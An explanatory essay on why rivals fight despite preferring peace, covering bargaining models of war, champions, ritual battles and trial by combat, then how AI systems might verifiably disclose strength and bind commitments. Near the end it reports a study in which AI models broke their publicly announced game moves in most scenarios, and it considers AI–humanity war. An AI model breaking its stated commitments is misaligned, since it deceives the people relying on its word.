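Preventive wars are more common, in his view. Suppose the disputed territory yields 100 a year for two years, and the winner of a war keeps it for whatever time remains. A is growing stronger, and its chance of winning will rise from 30% this year to 90% next year. If B fights now, it expects 130 (70% of 200, minus 10 in losses from fighting). If it waits, a war next year would be worth nothing to it (10% of 100, minus 10), so A will be able to demand the whole territory. Even if A gives B everything this year, B gets only 100 by waiting.

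A deal that gave B 140 over the two years would be better for both, because A would get 60 and expects only 50 from a war now. But A would have to leave B with 40 next year, when A could take everything. B therefore attacks now, although it knows A's strength and intentions perfectly well. The prospect of a worse peace is enough to make B attack, even if it does not fear that A will attack later.

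A concession can shift the balance of power. Slantchev (2003), in *The Principle of Convergence in Wartime Negotiations*, gives the example of the Sudetenland, which Czechoslovakia surrendered to Germany after the 1938 Munich agreement. The region contained impressive fortifications, so losing it made Czechoslovakia easier to defeat in any later war.

### Prizes that cannot be divided

Some prizes are hard to split. Only one prince can sit on a throne, and the Franco-Prussian War of 1870 grew out of a dispute over who should be king of Spain. If A must get either 0 or 100, no simple settlement falls between 60 and 80, the range that both sides would prefer to war.

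Fearon finds this explanation logically sound but less convincing than the other two. States can trade one issue for another or pay each other, as the United States did when it bought Louisiana and Alaska. They could also draw lots. Mafia bosses have reportedly used lotteries to divide construction contracts among families. A draw that gave A a 70% chance of the territory would be worth 70 to A and 30 to B, which is better for both than war. Such a draw is a weighted version of the coin toss Maynard Smith suggested for rational rivals in a war of attrition.

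However, the loser of the draw may not accept the result. If B loses, it gets nothing, but it still expects 20 from fighting. The draw therefore works only if something holds both sides to it, so this is largely a commitment problem too.

### Fighting as a source of information

If private information causes a war, fighting can help end it by revealing that information. Models of this process resemble the sequential assessment game, in which each exchange gives both animals a noisy sample of their relative strength. But states can also make offers while they fight, and each can learn from which offers the other refuses.

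In Slantchev's model, two states take turns proposing how to divide the prize. Each time one rejects a proposal, they fight a battle over one of a fixed number of objectives, such as forts. The war ends when they agree or when one side has taken every objective. Only one state knows how likely each side is to win a battle.

A later correction to the paper, also titled *The Principle of Convergence in Wartime Negotiations* (Slantchev, 2006), gives a numerical example. The uninformed state thinks there is a 10% chance that its opponent is strong and a 90% chance that its opponent is moderately strong. It would win 15% of battles against a strong opponent and 75% against a moderately strong one. If it wins the next battle, its estimate of the chance that its opponent is strong falls to 2%. If it loses, the estimate rises to 27%.

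A refused offer can reveal much more. Suppose the uninformed state holds six of the ten objectives. It could keep 32% of the prize by making an offer that both a strong and a moderately strong opponent would accept. It could also try to keep 35%, with an offer just good enough that a moderately strong opponent gains nothing by refusing it and posing as strong. The uninformed state makes the second offer because it yields 34% on average. If the opponent refuses, the uninformed state concludes that the opponent is strong. After a battle, the opponent demands better terms, and the uninformed state accepts them.

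So the strong opponent has to fight to prove its strength. Slantchev concludes that uncertainty hurts strong states and helps weak ones, which get better offers than they would if their weakness were known. He also notes that offers reveal so much in the model partly because each state has to answer a refusal with a proposal of its own. Real governments often decline to negotiate.

The correction fixes a mistake in the main proof of the 2003 paper. Slantchev had found that a moderately strong state would soon make an acceptable offer, while a strong one would make a demand that it knew the other side would refuse. In the corrected version, patient states of both kinds may make such demands, which delays a settlement. He says that his broader conclusions still hold. One is that two sides can settle without agreeing on who will win, as long as they agree closely enough on how likely each outcome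 is that they would lose more by fighting on than they could gain.

Darren Filson and Suzanne Werner's 2002 model is one of two related models that restrict who can make offers. As Slantchev describes it, only the uninformed state can propose terms, and each battle uses up some of both sides' limited resources. The uninformed state learns from refusals as well as from the fighting, though the version Filson and Werner solved allows only two battles.

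In Robert Powell's 2004 model, only the uninformed state can make offers. Fearon and Jin (2021), in *Armed Conflict Bargaining*, report that whether the states fight depends on what that state is uncertain about. If it doesn't know its opponent's cost of fighting and can make many offers before the first battle, the two sides tend to settle without a battle. If it doesn't know its opponent's strength, they may have to fight at least once.

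Alastair Smith and Allan Stam instead assumed that the two sides begin with different beliefs about their chances and revise them only in response to battles, not because the other side disagrees. To see how this can end a war, suppose A holds its estimate of 70% as if it had fought ten battles and won seven, while B holds its estimate of 40% as if A had won four out of ten. Each then adds the results of real battles to its tally and uses A's share of wins as the chance that A will win the war.

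After n battles, the gap between the two estimates is 3/(10 + n), because both sides add the same results. If finishing the war would still cost each side 10, the bargaining range reappears when the gap falls below 0.2, which takes six battles regardless of who wins them. The terms of the settlement depend on the results. If A wins three of the six, the estimates are about 63% and 44%, and A should get between 53 and 54.

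Slantchev objects that the players in Smith and Stam's model are not fully rational, since they ignore what their opponent's offers reveal. That may make the model a better description of some real leaders, especially those who think the enemy has simply misjudged the situation. Fighting brings the two sides' estimates closer together both in this model and in models based on private information. But if beliefs differ from the start, as in Smith and Stam's model, even sharing all their secrets beforehand might not prevent war.

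States may also fight even when they know everything relevant about each other. In *The Power to Hurt*, Slantchev (2003) modelled two such states and found that they could fight for a period, to the benefit of neither, even though peace was also a stable outcome.

### What the length of wars reveals

If losing states give up once they learn their opponent is stronger, wars should end sooner when the winner is more powerful. Briffa (2014), in *What Determines the Duration of War*, tested this with the method biologists use to distinguish mutual assessment from self-assessment. He analyzed 44 wars from 1823 to 2003 that had a clear winner and only one state on each side. His main measure of power was an index that combines population, military spending, military personnel, energy use, and iron and steel production, expressed as a share of the world total. He also looked separately at military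 personnel, total population, urban population and energy use.

Greater power made victory more likely on all five measures. Briffa then compared each side's power when it entered the war with how many days the war lasted. On the main index, wars were longer when the loser was more powerful (p = 0.02), as both forms of assessment predict. But they were also longer when the winner was more powerful (p = 0.015), whereas mutual assessment predicts shorter wars. The pattern was the same for the number of military personnel and similar for population, though the population result for losers was not quite significant. Urban population and energy use were not significantly linked to duration for either side.

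Briffa concluded that wars end through attrition rather than because the loser compares its strength with the winner's. The results do not fit simple self-assessment either, since that predicts a stronger link with the loser's power than with the winner's. He suggests that losers hold out until they reach their limit and that winners may continue longer than they need to, perhaps to discourage another war.

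The evidence against mutual assessment is weaker than it looks. Powerful states may tend to fight each other, and Briffa analysed winners and losers separately because their power was correlated. In the earlier example of two animals with randomly drawn sizes, suppose the loser gives its opponent's size a quarter as much weight as its own. Contest duration then correlates at 0.28 with the winner's size, even though any given loser leaves sooner when its opponent is larger. This could explain a weak positive link between duration and the winner's power, but not easily one as strong as Briffa found.

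The data also include only disputes that became wars. If a state assesses its opponent beforehand and backs down, the dispute never enters the data, just as a study of fights would miss the pigs that settled without fighting. Mutual assessment could therefore prevent many wars even if it does little to end those that start. States may also pay more attention to an opponent's determination than to its strength. Briffa cites work by Catherine and Jean-Pierre Langlois, who used the share of a state's population in its military as a sign of how much it was willing to bear, and found that this share influenced when its opponent gave up.

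### Why years of fighting may not be enough

Negotiators can exchange several offers in a day, so it is puzzling that wars caused by private information last for years. Fearon and Jin modelled a war in which one side can make offers as quickly as it likes. If the only uncertainty is about the other side's cost of fighting, the expected length of the war shrinks towards zero. The side making offers cannot resist improving them quickly, and its opponent, knowing this, waits for a good one. But if the uncertainty is about strength, the war can last for years.

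Rivals may keep fighting because accepting an offer can reveal weakness. Suppose a government is fighting rebels over a prize worth 100. Strong rebels could expect 50 from continuing to fight, and weak ones 20. Weak rebels can pose as strong, so they might hold out for 45. But strong rebels would refuse 45, so if the rebels accept it, the government learns that they are weak. If the government could expect 60 from fighting weak rebels, it will go back to war rather than settle for the remaining 55. The weak rebels foresee this and refuse, so the government has no reason to make the offer.

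In Fearon and Jin's model, the two sides can fight for a long time while making only offers that both know will fail. The government learns slowly, from the fighting, whether the rebels are weak or strong. In one example, the government at first thinks the two are equally likely, weak rebels have a 20% chance of being crushed each year, and strong rebels cannot be crushed. If the rebels survive five years, the chance that they are strong rises only to 75%. Once the government is sure enough that they are strong, it suddenly makes a serious offer. Fearon and Jin argue that this fits the historical record, in which warring sides often keep incompatible aims for long periods and then move abruptly to a peace conference.

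Baliga and Sjostrom (2026) reach a similar conclusion by a more general method in *Long Wars*. A strong side insists on a large share, but its opponent concedes it only after the strong side has fought long enough to prove its strength. Baliga and Sjostrom calculate a minimum for the expected length of the war, so better-designed negotiations could not remove the delay entirely.

Private information and commitment problems could both have prolonged the war in Ukraine. Russia launched its full-scale invasion in February 2022, and the two countries were still fighting more than three years later. By then each had seen much of the other's army, but they could still disagree about how long each side's soldiers, economy and foreign support would last. Either might also have feared that a concession would look like weakness and lead to further demands.

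Ukraine's requests for security guarantees from its allies point to a commitment problem. If Russia could use a ceasefire to rebuild its army and attack again, Ukraine might reject terms it would accept if it expected Russia to keep them. More battles could bring the two sides' estimates of their strength closer together but would not make a Russian promise enforceable. A war caused only by a commitment problem should continue until one side is beaten, the fighting changes what each side could gain by breaking an agreement, or an outside power can enforce one. Slantchev notes that most wars end in a negotiated settlement before either side collapses, which suggests that commitment problems are often absent or can be overcome.

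## Have champions, duels and ritual battles replaced wars?

If fighting can settle a dispute by showing which side is stronger, a smaller fight might do the same with fewer deaths. People have sent champions in place of armies, fought battles with weak weapons, and had courts decide lawsuits by combat. But the loser still needs a reason to accept the result, as with drawing lots.

Suppose again that two states dispute a territory worth 100 and that a war would cost each of them 10. Neither knows which has the stronger army, but the stronger one would win a war 80% of the time. They agree to let a duel between champions decide who gets the territory. A weak army may have an excellent champion, so suppose the stronger army's champion wins only 55% of the time. The side that loses the duel then lowers its estimated chance of winning a war from 50% to 47%. It can expect 37 from going to war (47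 minus the cost of 10) and nothing from honoring the agreement.

A more accurate test would help, but might not be enough. If the stronger side won the test 95% of the time, the loser would estimate its chance of winning a war at 23% and expect 13 from fighting. It might accept a small share of the territory, but it would fight rather than give up all of it. To give up everything willingly, it must either think its chance of winning a war is below 10% or expect to lose more by breaking the agreement than it could gain by fighting. Oaths, hostages, custom or a stronger third party can make that loss large enough, which is one way around the commitment problem.

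### Champions in place of armies

Herodotus's *Histories* (1920 translation) describes the most famous attempt to replace a battle. In the sixth century BC, Sparta had occupied Thyrea, a district that belonged to Argos. The two armies agreed that 300 men from each side would fight for it. Everyone else would go home, so that neither army could step in if its men were losing.

By nightfall only three of the 600 were alive. The two Argives among them thought they had won and ran back to Argos. The one Spartan, Othryades, stripped the Argive dead of their arms and stayed at his post. When the armies returned the next day, the Argives claimed victory because more of their men had survived, and the Spartans claimed it because their man had held the field. The argument turned into a battle in which many more died, and Sparta won.

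Herodotus wrote about a century later, and some details, such as the lone Spartan survivor, may be legend. In his account, the two sides had not agreed on what would count as winning, and nobody had the authority to judge between their claims. The losing side might have accepted a one-sided result, but both had lost nearly all of their 300 men, so the balance between the armies had hardly changed and neither had much reason to back down.

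The combat added 597 deaths to the battle it was meant to prevent. In a commentary on Herodotus, Arieti points out that these were each side's best men, and compares the episode with the *Iliad*, in which the Greeks and Trojans also go back to war. In the Bible, Goliath promises that his people will serve the Israelites if he loses, but when David kills him the Philistines run and the Israelites chase them. The people who told the *Iliad* and the biblical story evidently did not expect such agreements to hold, though neither story is good evidence of what real armies did.

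Historians know more about the combat near Barletta, in southern Italy, in 1503. A French army was blockading a smaller Spanish force in the port, and the two sides held a series of duels and tournaments. According to History of War's *Siege of Barletta in Apulia, August 1502-April 1503*, 13 Italian knights beat 13 French ones in one of the most famous. The war went on, and about 6,000 more Spanish troops arrived in April. The knights had fought for honour, not for the town, so the French could accept defeat without giving up anything that mattered to the war.

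The economist Peter Leeson describes combat between single representatives of enemy groups as a diplomatic way to reduce the cost of war (*Trial by Battle*, 2011). This could work if both sides dreaded a battle enough to accept almost any alternative. In the example of the two states, the loser of the duel would willingly give up the whole territory only if a war cost each side at least 47, instead of 10.

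### The Maring "nothing fight"

A test that involves most of the fighters on both sides should predict the outcome of a war better than a duel does. The Maring of New Guinea had something close to such a test. They lived in small territorial groups, with no leaders who had authority to settle disputes between them. In *Ritual Regulation of Environmental Relations among a New Guinea People*, Roy Rappaport argues that their cycle of rituals limited how often they fought and helped them mobilize allies.

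Most Maring fights had two stages, and the first was called a "nothing fight" or "small fight". A group with a grievance gave its enemy a day or two's notice, and both sides cleared the undergrowth from an agreed fight ground. If one side's clearing party found the other at work, it withdrew until the other had finished. The warriors then lined up within bowshot, behind shields about five feet high, and shot at each other with arrows that had no feathers to steady them and seldom killed. This could go on for four or five days.

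During those days, each side could see how many allies the other had brought. Many allies had relatives on the other side and little interest in a war. In one fight, some of them lamented loudly instead of shouting insults. In another, neutral neighbours stood on a knoll, told both sides to leave and threw rocks at them. A death could end the dispute if it evened the score for an earlier killing. A group that was clearly outnumbered might also flee before the serious fighting began. Some informants remembered a case of this, but others disagreed.

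Often, perhaps usually, the two sides went on to a "true fight" with axes and spears. Even then, they could face each other for weeks with few casualties, each waiting for a day when the other's allies failed to appear. One group, the Tsembaga, lost 18 people, including six women and children, on the day its main allies stayed away and the enemy charged. Another group heard that its main allies weren't coming and fled with its families and pigs instead of going to the fight ground.

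These cases suggest why a nothing fight might fail to settle a dispute. It showed how many allies had come, but the side whose allies kept coming longest often won, and the allies themselves may not have known how long that would be. When an ally's absence finally revealed which side was weaker, the stronger side could attack at once. But the evidence is thin, because it comes mostly from old men's accounts of past wars.

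### The Dani battles

The Dani, another people of the New Guinea highlands, were still fighting formal battles in 1961, when a Harvard expedition came to film and study them. *Gardens of War* (Gardner, Heider and Mead, 1969) describes days of ten to twenty short clashes. Men smoked and gossiped behind the lines, and the two sides shouted personal insults that made both laugh.

Few people died in these battles. *The History of the Culture of War* quotes the anthropologist Karl Heider's count for five and a half months of 1961. He recorded no deaths in nine battles, two of which never properly started, and the deaths of six men and boys in nine raids. Lawrence Keeley's *War Before Civilization* (1996) gives two deaths in seven battles and seven in nine raids. The counts differ, but in both, most of the deaths occurred in raids.

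Raiders crept into enemy territory hoping to find someone alone. In one raid that Gardner and colleagues describe, 14 men set out to avenge a small boy whom the enemy had stabbed to death in an ambush. They had waited through several formal battles for a chance. An enemy sentry saw them coming, his side let them walk into a trap, and one raider died, so his relatives also had a death to avenge. Gardner and colleagues estimate that battles, ambushes and raids killed ten to twenty people a year on each side.

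The Dani said they fought to placate the ghosts of people the enemy had killed. A show of strength could not end such a war, because a death had to be avenged even if the enemy was much weaker. An introduction to the expedition's film, *Dead Birds*, describes battles and raids that went on long after people had forgotten the original disputes.

The worst killing happened within an alliance. Early on 4 June 1966, hundreds of men attacked their allies' nearby settlements and killed about 125 people in an hour. At the rate Gardner and colleagues give, one side would lose that many people in battles and raids over roughly six to twelve years. The formal battles of 1961 had been against a different enemy, so they had not tested these two groups against each other.

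It is also unclear how much the Dani held back in battle. Heider pointed out that they did not shoot in volleys or put feathers on their arrows, as they might have done if killing were their only aim. But Keeley notes that they barbed their war arrows, or smeared them with mud or grease to infect wounds, and did neither to their hunting arrows. Roscoe (2011) argues that they were trying to kill each other but that waterlogged ground made this difficult. If he is right, the death toll was low more because of the terrain than because of any rule of restraint.

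### The Aztec flower wars

Scholars have a similar disagreement about the Aztecs' flower wars, in which the Aztecs and rival states sent warriors to fight at an agreed time and place, and each side took captives for sacrifice. The anthropologist Ross Hassig has argued that flower wars also displayed Aztec strength and wore down opponents that were too strong to conquer quickly. On this view, they were an early stage of conquest, not a replacement for it. The conflict with Chalco, a neighbouring people, began as a flower war, grew deadlier over several decades and ended in Chalco's defeat. No reliable casualty figures exist, and most written accounts date from after the Spanish conquest.

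### Trial by battle in England

English courts gave the loser of a combat a much stronger reason to accept the result. From the Norman Conquest of 1066 until 1179, trial by battle was their main way of deciding who owned disputed land. Leeson writes that when the evidence did not settle the matter, each side put forward a champion, often a hired fighter. The two fought with short clubs and small shields until one died or surrendered by crying "craven". If neither had won by the time the stars came out, the land stayed with its current holder. The judges then announced the owner and the king ordered the sheriff to hand over the land, so a loser who kept fighting would have had to defy the king as well as his opponent.

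Leeson argues that a champion's skill revealed how much the litigant who hired him was willing to pay for the land, although it was no guide to who really owned it. One abbot agreed to pay Henry of Fernberg, a thirteenth-century champion, £20, while John of Smerill, a lesser fighter, was to get £8 if he won. Another abbot hired seven champions so that his opponent would have to hire a second-rate one.

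In Leeson's model, a litigant's chance of winning equals his share of the total spending on champions. Suppose the land is worth 60 to one litigant and 40 to the other. The first does best to spend 14.4 and the second 9.6, so they spend 24 in total and the first wins 60% of the time. In an ordinary auction, the first litigant would always win, but he would have to bid just over 40.

Leeson treats this spending as a cost to society, because whoever receives the money has a reason to encourage false claims. Combat also has a 40% chance of giving the land to someone who values it 20 less, which adds an average cost of 8. The total cost is 32 for combat and 40 for the auction. In this model, combat is cheaper whenever the lower valuation is more than half the higher one.

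A rich litigant could still outspend a poorer one who valued the land more. Leeson replies that the courts seem to have barred battles between people of widely different status. Litigants might also have borrowed money to hire champions, though it is unclear whether anyone made such loans.

Once both litigants know who the champions are, they can estimate the likely result and settle without a fight. The historian M. J. Russell found 598 English cases from 1200 to 1250 that mention trial by battle. The parties formally pledged to fight in 226 of them, and champions fought in 123, about one in five of all the cases. Leeson takes this as evidence that most litigants settled. But more than half of the cases in which the parties pledged to fight ended in combat. Some of the cases without a fight may have ended because a litigant died or failed to appear, and two-thirds of the fights were in criminal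 trials.

The fights were rarely deadly. Russell found only one land dispute in which a champion died. If the parties settled at the last moment, the judges sometimes had the champions strike a blow or two anyway to please the crowd.

A settlement could also divide what a fight would have awarded to one side. Godfrey and Juliana de Shobnall settled when their champions were already in the arena. Juliana got an acre of the disputed land and 20 shillings at once, and Godfrey kept the rest until his death, when it would pass to her.

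In another twelfth-century case, between a prior and a knight named Edward, the champions wore each other out and sat down, neither daring to attack. The prior and Edward then agreed that Edward would keep the land and pay 19 shillings a year for it. Even a fight that both sides watched could leave one of them with private information. Edward's champion had lost his sight in the fight, and the prior could surely have demanded more had he known.

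### Song duels and duels of honour

In some Inuit communities, two people could settle a grievance by singing. They took turns mocking each other in front of an audience, whose laughter showed who had done better. The contest tested wit and popularity instead of strength. Popularity mattered in a small community because a loser who attacked his rival afterwards risked turning people he depended on against him.

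Duels of honour were private fights over insults. They were often illegal, and no court awarded the winner a prize. They tested nerve and skill with a weapon, but luck played a large part. The loser usually had nothing to hand over, so the result needed little enforcement. By turning up, both men showed that they would risk death to defend their reputations, which could be enough to end the quarrel whoever won. Men were under social pressure to fight, because refusing a challenge could damage their standing. Duelling could limit a quarrel to two people, but it could also make men risk their lives over insults they would otherwise have ignored.

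### Did these customs reduce violence?

Arranged battles often killed a small share of the fighters. In several examples from Africa, California and New Guinea, Keeley found that fewer than 2% of the warriors died. Such losses add up when battles are frequent. If each battle killed 1% of a group's warriors and the group fought six a year, about a quarter of the original warriors would be dead within five years.

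Keeley argues that raids, massacres and the pursuit of beaten enemies made warfare in societies without states much deadlier than its formal battles suggest. One Yanomamo village in Venezuela lost 5% of its people to 25 raids in 15 months. But battles were sometimes deadlier than the pursuit that followed. A Maring clan of 600 lost 3% of its people in a battle and another 2% in the rout.

We cannot tell from these figures whether raids would have killed more people without the formal battles. Researchers would need to compare death rates in otherwise similar societies with and without the custom. Lemonnier reports that the Anga of New Guinea, for example, had no ritualized phase of war and relied on ambush and treachery. But a simple comparison could mislead, because shared ties may have produced both the formal battles and the restraint. Keeley found that people in several societies fought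 restrained battles only against members of their own tribe or language group, and fought outsiders without limits.

Formal battles could also serve as training. Dani boys watched from a safe distance and learned what they would need to know once they were old enough to join in. *The History of the Culture of War* suggests that the battles kept warriors in practice for more serious wars, although the Dani did not give this as a reason. If the book is right, battles that killed few people may have made later attacks more effective.

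Among the Enga, also in New Guinea, war may have helped enemies return to peace. *From Spears to M-16s* argues that groups fought largely to retaliate and restore a balance of power, so that they could resume trade and exchange with each other. If so, both sides could gain by stopping, even if neither had proved itself stronger.

A loser will also accept defeat more easily if it has somewhere to go. Heider (1970) found little pressure on land among the Dani, and people could move without much difficulty. After a brawl in January 1963 in which one man died, the weaker faction moved a few kilometres away, although no authority had ordered the two groups to separate. They stayed on polite terms and did not fight again.

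Losers can also end a fight by surrendering, as long as they trust the winners to spare them. Keeley argues that modern armies have more elaborate surrender rituals than the societies he studied. In 1944, the German commander of the citadel at Cherbourg asked the Americans to fire artillery at its main gate so that he would have a pretext to surrender. Both sides already knew who was stronger, so the shelling did not need to show it. Where victors usually slaughtered the losers, as in Tahiti, a weaker side had much less reason to surrender, even if it knew it would lose.

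## When would AI systems reveal their strength to avoid a conflict?

Arranged battles and fights between champions gave rivals some evidence of who was stronger, but people could die in them, and the loser often had little reason to accept the result. AI systems might handle both problems better. One system could show its strength by letting another inspect a copy of it, and it might bind itself to an agreement by rewriting its own code.

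AI agents may come into conflict on behalf of rival owners, for example in trading or lawsuits. The relevant strength is then mostly the owner's, such as how long a company can afford to stay in court. A judge can also enforce a settlement. Advanced systems with aims of their own might also come into conflict, with each other or with people. *A high-level model of AI bargaining* (DiGiovanni, 2026) suggests that AI systems could bargain over computing power, payment for their work, or the rules that a jointly trained successor would follow. *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (Goldstein, 2025) considers a war between AI and humanity. There may be nobody to enforce a settlement in such cases, as is often true of conflicts between states.

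### Why capable systems might still fight

Even very capable AI systems could end up in a fight that all of them would rather have avoided. In *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, Clifton (2022) explains how this could happen with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities at least as broad as a person's. Private information and commitment problems are two of the causes, both identified by Fearon.

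Clifton adds a third cause of conflict, miscoordination. Suppose one system has irrevocably committed to accepting no less than half of a resource, and another to no less than 70%. Each may have made a sensible guess about what the other would demand, but they will still fight, even if they know each other's strength and keep every promise.

Some systems might also be spiteful, meaning that they value harm to their rivals. That harm would offset some of their own losses from fighting and so narrow the bargaining range. Training could produce spite if it rewards a system for finishing ahead of its opponents rather than for doing well itself. Clifton thinks a system is unlikely to be so spiteful that it would prefer conflict to any settlement its rival would accept.

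Private information leads to conflict only if the side that has it can't reveal it or would rather not. If two AI systems each knew exactly how able and willing the other was to fight, and could keep agreements, they would have a peaceful outcome open to them, but being software doesn't guarantee that they would find it. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) cites a 2017 experiment on negotiation with private information, in which an AI trained by trial and error failed to reach agreement with people more often than one trained to imitate people.

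### The unravelling argument

Talk alone may not help, because a weak system can claim to be strong. Verifiable disclosure means revealing private information in a form the other side can check, so a weak system can stay silent but cannot convincingly claim to be strong. In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom argued that the possibility of such disclosure can be enough to reveal all the private information. Grossman was writing about sellers who know the quality of their goods, and Clifton applies the argument to fighting.

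Suppose a system's strength is a whole number from 1 to 10, each equally likely, and the system can prove its strength without using any resources. Its rival concedes a share, in points, equal to the strength it expects the system to have.

If every system stayed silent, each would get the average, 5.5. Systems of strength 6 to 10 would do better by disclosing. Once they do, silence means a strength of 1 to 5, so a silent system gets only 3, and systems of strength 4 and 5 disclose too. The remaining three average 2, so the one of strength 3 discloses. That lowers the average to 1.5, and the system of strength 2 discloses. Only the system of strength 1 stays silent, and its rival can infer its exact strength from that.

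The systems don't have to go through these steps one by one, because each can foresee the outcome. In this example, disclosure only moves points from weak systems to strong ones, so the average stays at 5.5. Disclosure produces an overall gain when it prevents a fight between rivals that would otherwise have misjudged each other.

### When strong systems stay silent

If systems lose many points by proving their strength, the process stops early. For example, if proof takes away 2 points, systems of strength 8 to 10 disclose first, then 7, then 6. Only systems of strength 1 to 5 are still silent, and each gets 3 points, the average of their strengths. A system of strength 5 would also end up with 3 points if it disclosed, so it gains nothing by doing so. If proof takes away 5 points, even the strongest system stays silent.

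Some systems may have no way to prove their strength. Suppose half the systems at each strength lack proof, and rivals cannot tell which ones. Silence is then weaker evidence of low strength, because a strong system without proof is also silent. A silent system gets about 4.6 points, so systems of strength 4 or less stay silent even if they have proof. A system of strength 10 without proof also gets about 4.6 points, and it might prefer to fight.

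Disclosure can also expose a weakness. DiGiovanni and Clifton adapt an example from Slantchev and Tarar in which country A offers country B part of a disputed territory, and B either accepts or fights. Suppose the territory is worth 100 and a war would cost each side 10. B is equally likely to be weak, with a 30% chance of winning, or strong, with a 70% chance. Only B knows which it is.

A's best offer to B is 20, which is what a weak B expects from war. A weak B accepts, but a strong B expects 60 from war and fights. A averages 50 with this offer, but would get only 40 if it offered 60 to avoid war.

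B could prove its strength by letting A's inspectors in, but they would also learn which of two places is B's weak point. Suppose that if A makes a sneak attack on the weak point, A gains 5 and B loses 15, but if A attacks the other place, A loses 8. A will not attack if it has to guess. Once its inspectors find the weak point, A offers a strong B 60 and then attacks anyway. That leaves B with 45, so a strong B prefers war to letting the inspectors in.

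A strong B would gain nothing by revealing its strength, even if it had no weak point, because A would offer it only the 60 it expects from war. Even a slight loss from being inspected could then be enough to stop B from revealing its strength.

An AI system faces a similar risk if it can prove its strength only by handing over its source code or its entire neural network, because a rival might find something there to exploit. If it could prove its strength while keeping the rest hidden, it would not need a promise from its rival.

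Rivals may stay silent even when disclosure is free and exposes no weakness. In *Commitment games with conditional information revelation* (2022), an earlier version of the same work, DiGiovanni and Clifton describe two firms bidding for a prize. The higher bidder wins, but both firms pay their bids. Each firm knows only its own valuation of the prize, which is equally likely to be anywhere between zero and some maximum. In one equilibrium, neither firm reveals its valuation, and together they spend, on average, half of what the prize is worth to the winner.

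### Disclosure in return for a promise

B might let the inspectors in if A first promised not to attack the weak point. But *Conditional Recall* (2025) notes that parties often cannot credibly promise to use shared information only for mutual benefit. DiGiovanni and Clifton therefore consider what rivals could achieve if they could make disclosure depend on a binding commitment.

In this game, each player hands its decisions to a "device", such as a computer program. All players submit their devices at the same time. Based on the other devices, each device decides which players receive its owner's private information, and then what action to take. For example, B's device could be set to reveal all of B's private information only if A's device will offer agreed terms and not exploit the weak point.

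The terms of a deal could match each side's chance of winning a war. Clifton describes a deal in which one side reveals both its strength and a military secret, and the other commits not to exploit the secret. They then hold a lottery that each side wins with the same probability as it would win a war. In the example, a strong B would have a 70% chance of getting the whole territory and a weak B a 30% chance. If they can divide the territory, giving B 70% or 30% of it has the same average value as the lottery.

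These are the average payoffs in the example:

| | B is weak | B is strong |
|---|---|---|
| **No disclosure** | A 80, B 20 | A 20, B 60 (war) |
| **Disclosure without a promise** | A 85, B 5 | A 45, B 45 |
| **Disclosure with a promise, then the lottery** | A 70, B 30 | A 30, B 70 |

B does best with the promise and the lottery, whether it is weak or strong. A averages 50 with either the lottery or no disclosure, so it loses nothing by agreeing. The disclosure has to be verifiable, because a weak B could get 70 instead of 30 by passing for a strong one. The commitment must also cover the result of the lottery, because the loser could otherwise go to war.

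DiGiovanni and Clifton prove a much more general result. If the players could together bring about an outcome that gives each of them, whatever its private information, at least as much as it could secure if the others tried to minimize its payoff, then some set of devices makes that outcome an equilibrium. If one player submits a different device, the others reveal nothing to it and punish it, so it gets no more than it would have by complying. Players can reach efficient outcomes this way, meaning ones that nobody could improve for one player without making another worse off.

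The theorem shows that a settlement is possible but doesn't guarantee one. In the example, war is also an equilibrium, and so are many other divisions of the territory. A may also dislike the lottery. If it thinks there is only a 25% chance that B is strong, it averages 65 by making its low offer without disclosure and 60 with the lottery. B could push A to accept the lottery by committing to fight otherwise, since A would average only 50 from war. But if A committed to different terms at the same moment, they would fight because their commitments conflict.

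### What the commitments require

The simplest device is a program that cooperates if the other player's source code is identical to its own and otherwise betrays. In 2004 Moshe Tennenholtz had each player submit such a program to solve the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player does better by betraying the other, although both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual betrayal. Rivals that wrote their programs separately would rarely write identical code.

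DiGiovanni and Clifton also designed a program that judges its counterpart by its behaviour rather than by the text of its code. It simulates the other program and cooperates if that program discloses and cooperates too. The other program may be simulating it in turn, so the simulations could nest forever. To prevent this, at each level the program has a small chance, ε, of cooperating with fewer checks or none.

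This lets a cheat gain a little. If ε is 1%, the gain is at most about 2% of the largest payoff in the game, but two copies of the program would nest their simulations about 10,000 levels deep, on average, before stopping. If ε is 10%, the average depth falls to about 110 levels, but the limit on the gain rises to about 23%.

The theorem also assumes that the players start with the same estimates of how likely each level of strength is, and that they share a trustworthy source of random numbers. Each player must be sure that the code it has read is the code that will run. Reading a program may reveal private information its owner wanted to protect.

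DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest that AI agents could put copies of themselves in a secure box, where the copies could inspect each other's full code but not act on the outside world. The copies would report only what the agents had agreed, through their commitment devices, to disclose, and the box would delete its contents if a copy tried to send more. But these devices may not work together if different developers built them without coordinating, and one system might then be unable to understand what another had committed to.

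In 2023 DiGiovanni and Clifton judged that neither AI systems nor human institutions had the transparency or the ability to commit that the theorem requires. Public announcements are a poor substitute for either. In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026), experimenters told four AI models released in 2025 which moves they had publicly announced in a game, then asked for their actual moves. The prompt did not bind the models to their announcements, and they broke them in 54–68% of scenarios, depending on the model.

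Even after full disclosure, the rivals must agree on how strength translates into a chance of winning. Goldstein argues that this would be unusually hard for AI and humanity. They would have no earlier wars to learn from and no obvious way to convert an AI's test score into its odds of victory. They might also draw different conclusions from the same data. If both sides stay too optimistic, they cannot agree on a settlement or on the odds for a lottery.

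### When the ability to disclose does harm

A party can be worse off because it is able to prove its strength, even if proof is free and cannot be faked. Mattsson, Berker and colleagues (2026), in *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety*, give an example with an attacker, a defender and an AI that wants to help the defender. The defender is equally likely to be strong or weak. The AI knows which and can prove it publicly. These are the payoffs, with the defender's first and the attacker's second:

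| | Defender is strong | Defender is weak |
|---|---|---|
| **Major attack** | 0, −2 | −10, 3 |
| **Minor attack** | 2, 1 | 2, 2 |
| **No attack** | 3, 2 | 3, 0 |

Without the AI, the attacker does not know how strong the defender is. It averages 0.5 from a major attack, 1.5 from a minor one and 1 from not attacking, so it makes a minor attack and the defender gets 2.

When the AI is present and the defender is strong, the AI proves the defender's strength, the attacker holds back, and the defender gets 3. But the attacker now takes silence as a sign of weakness and responds with a major attack, so a weak defender gets −10. The AI's presence therefore lowers the defender's average payoff from 2 to −3.5.

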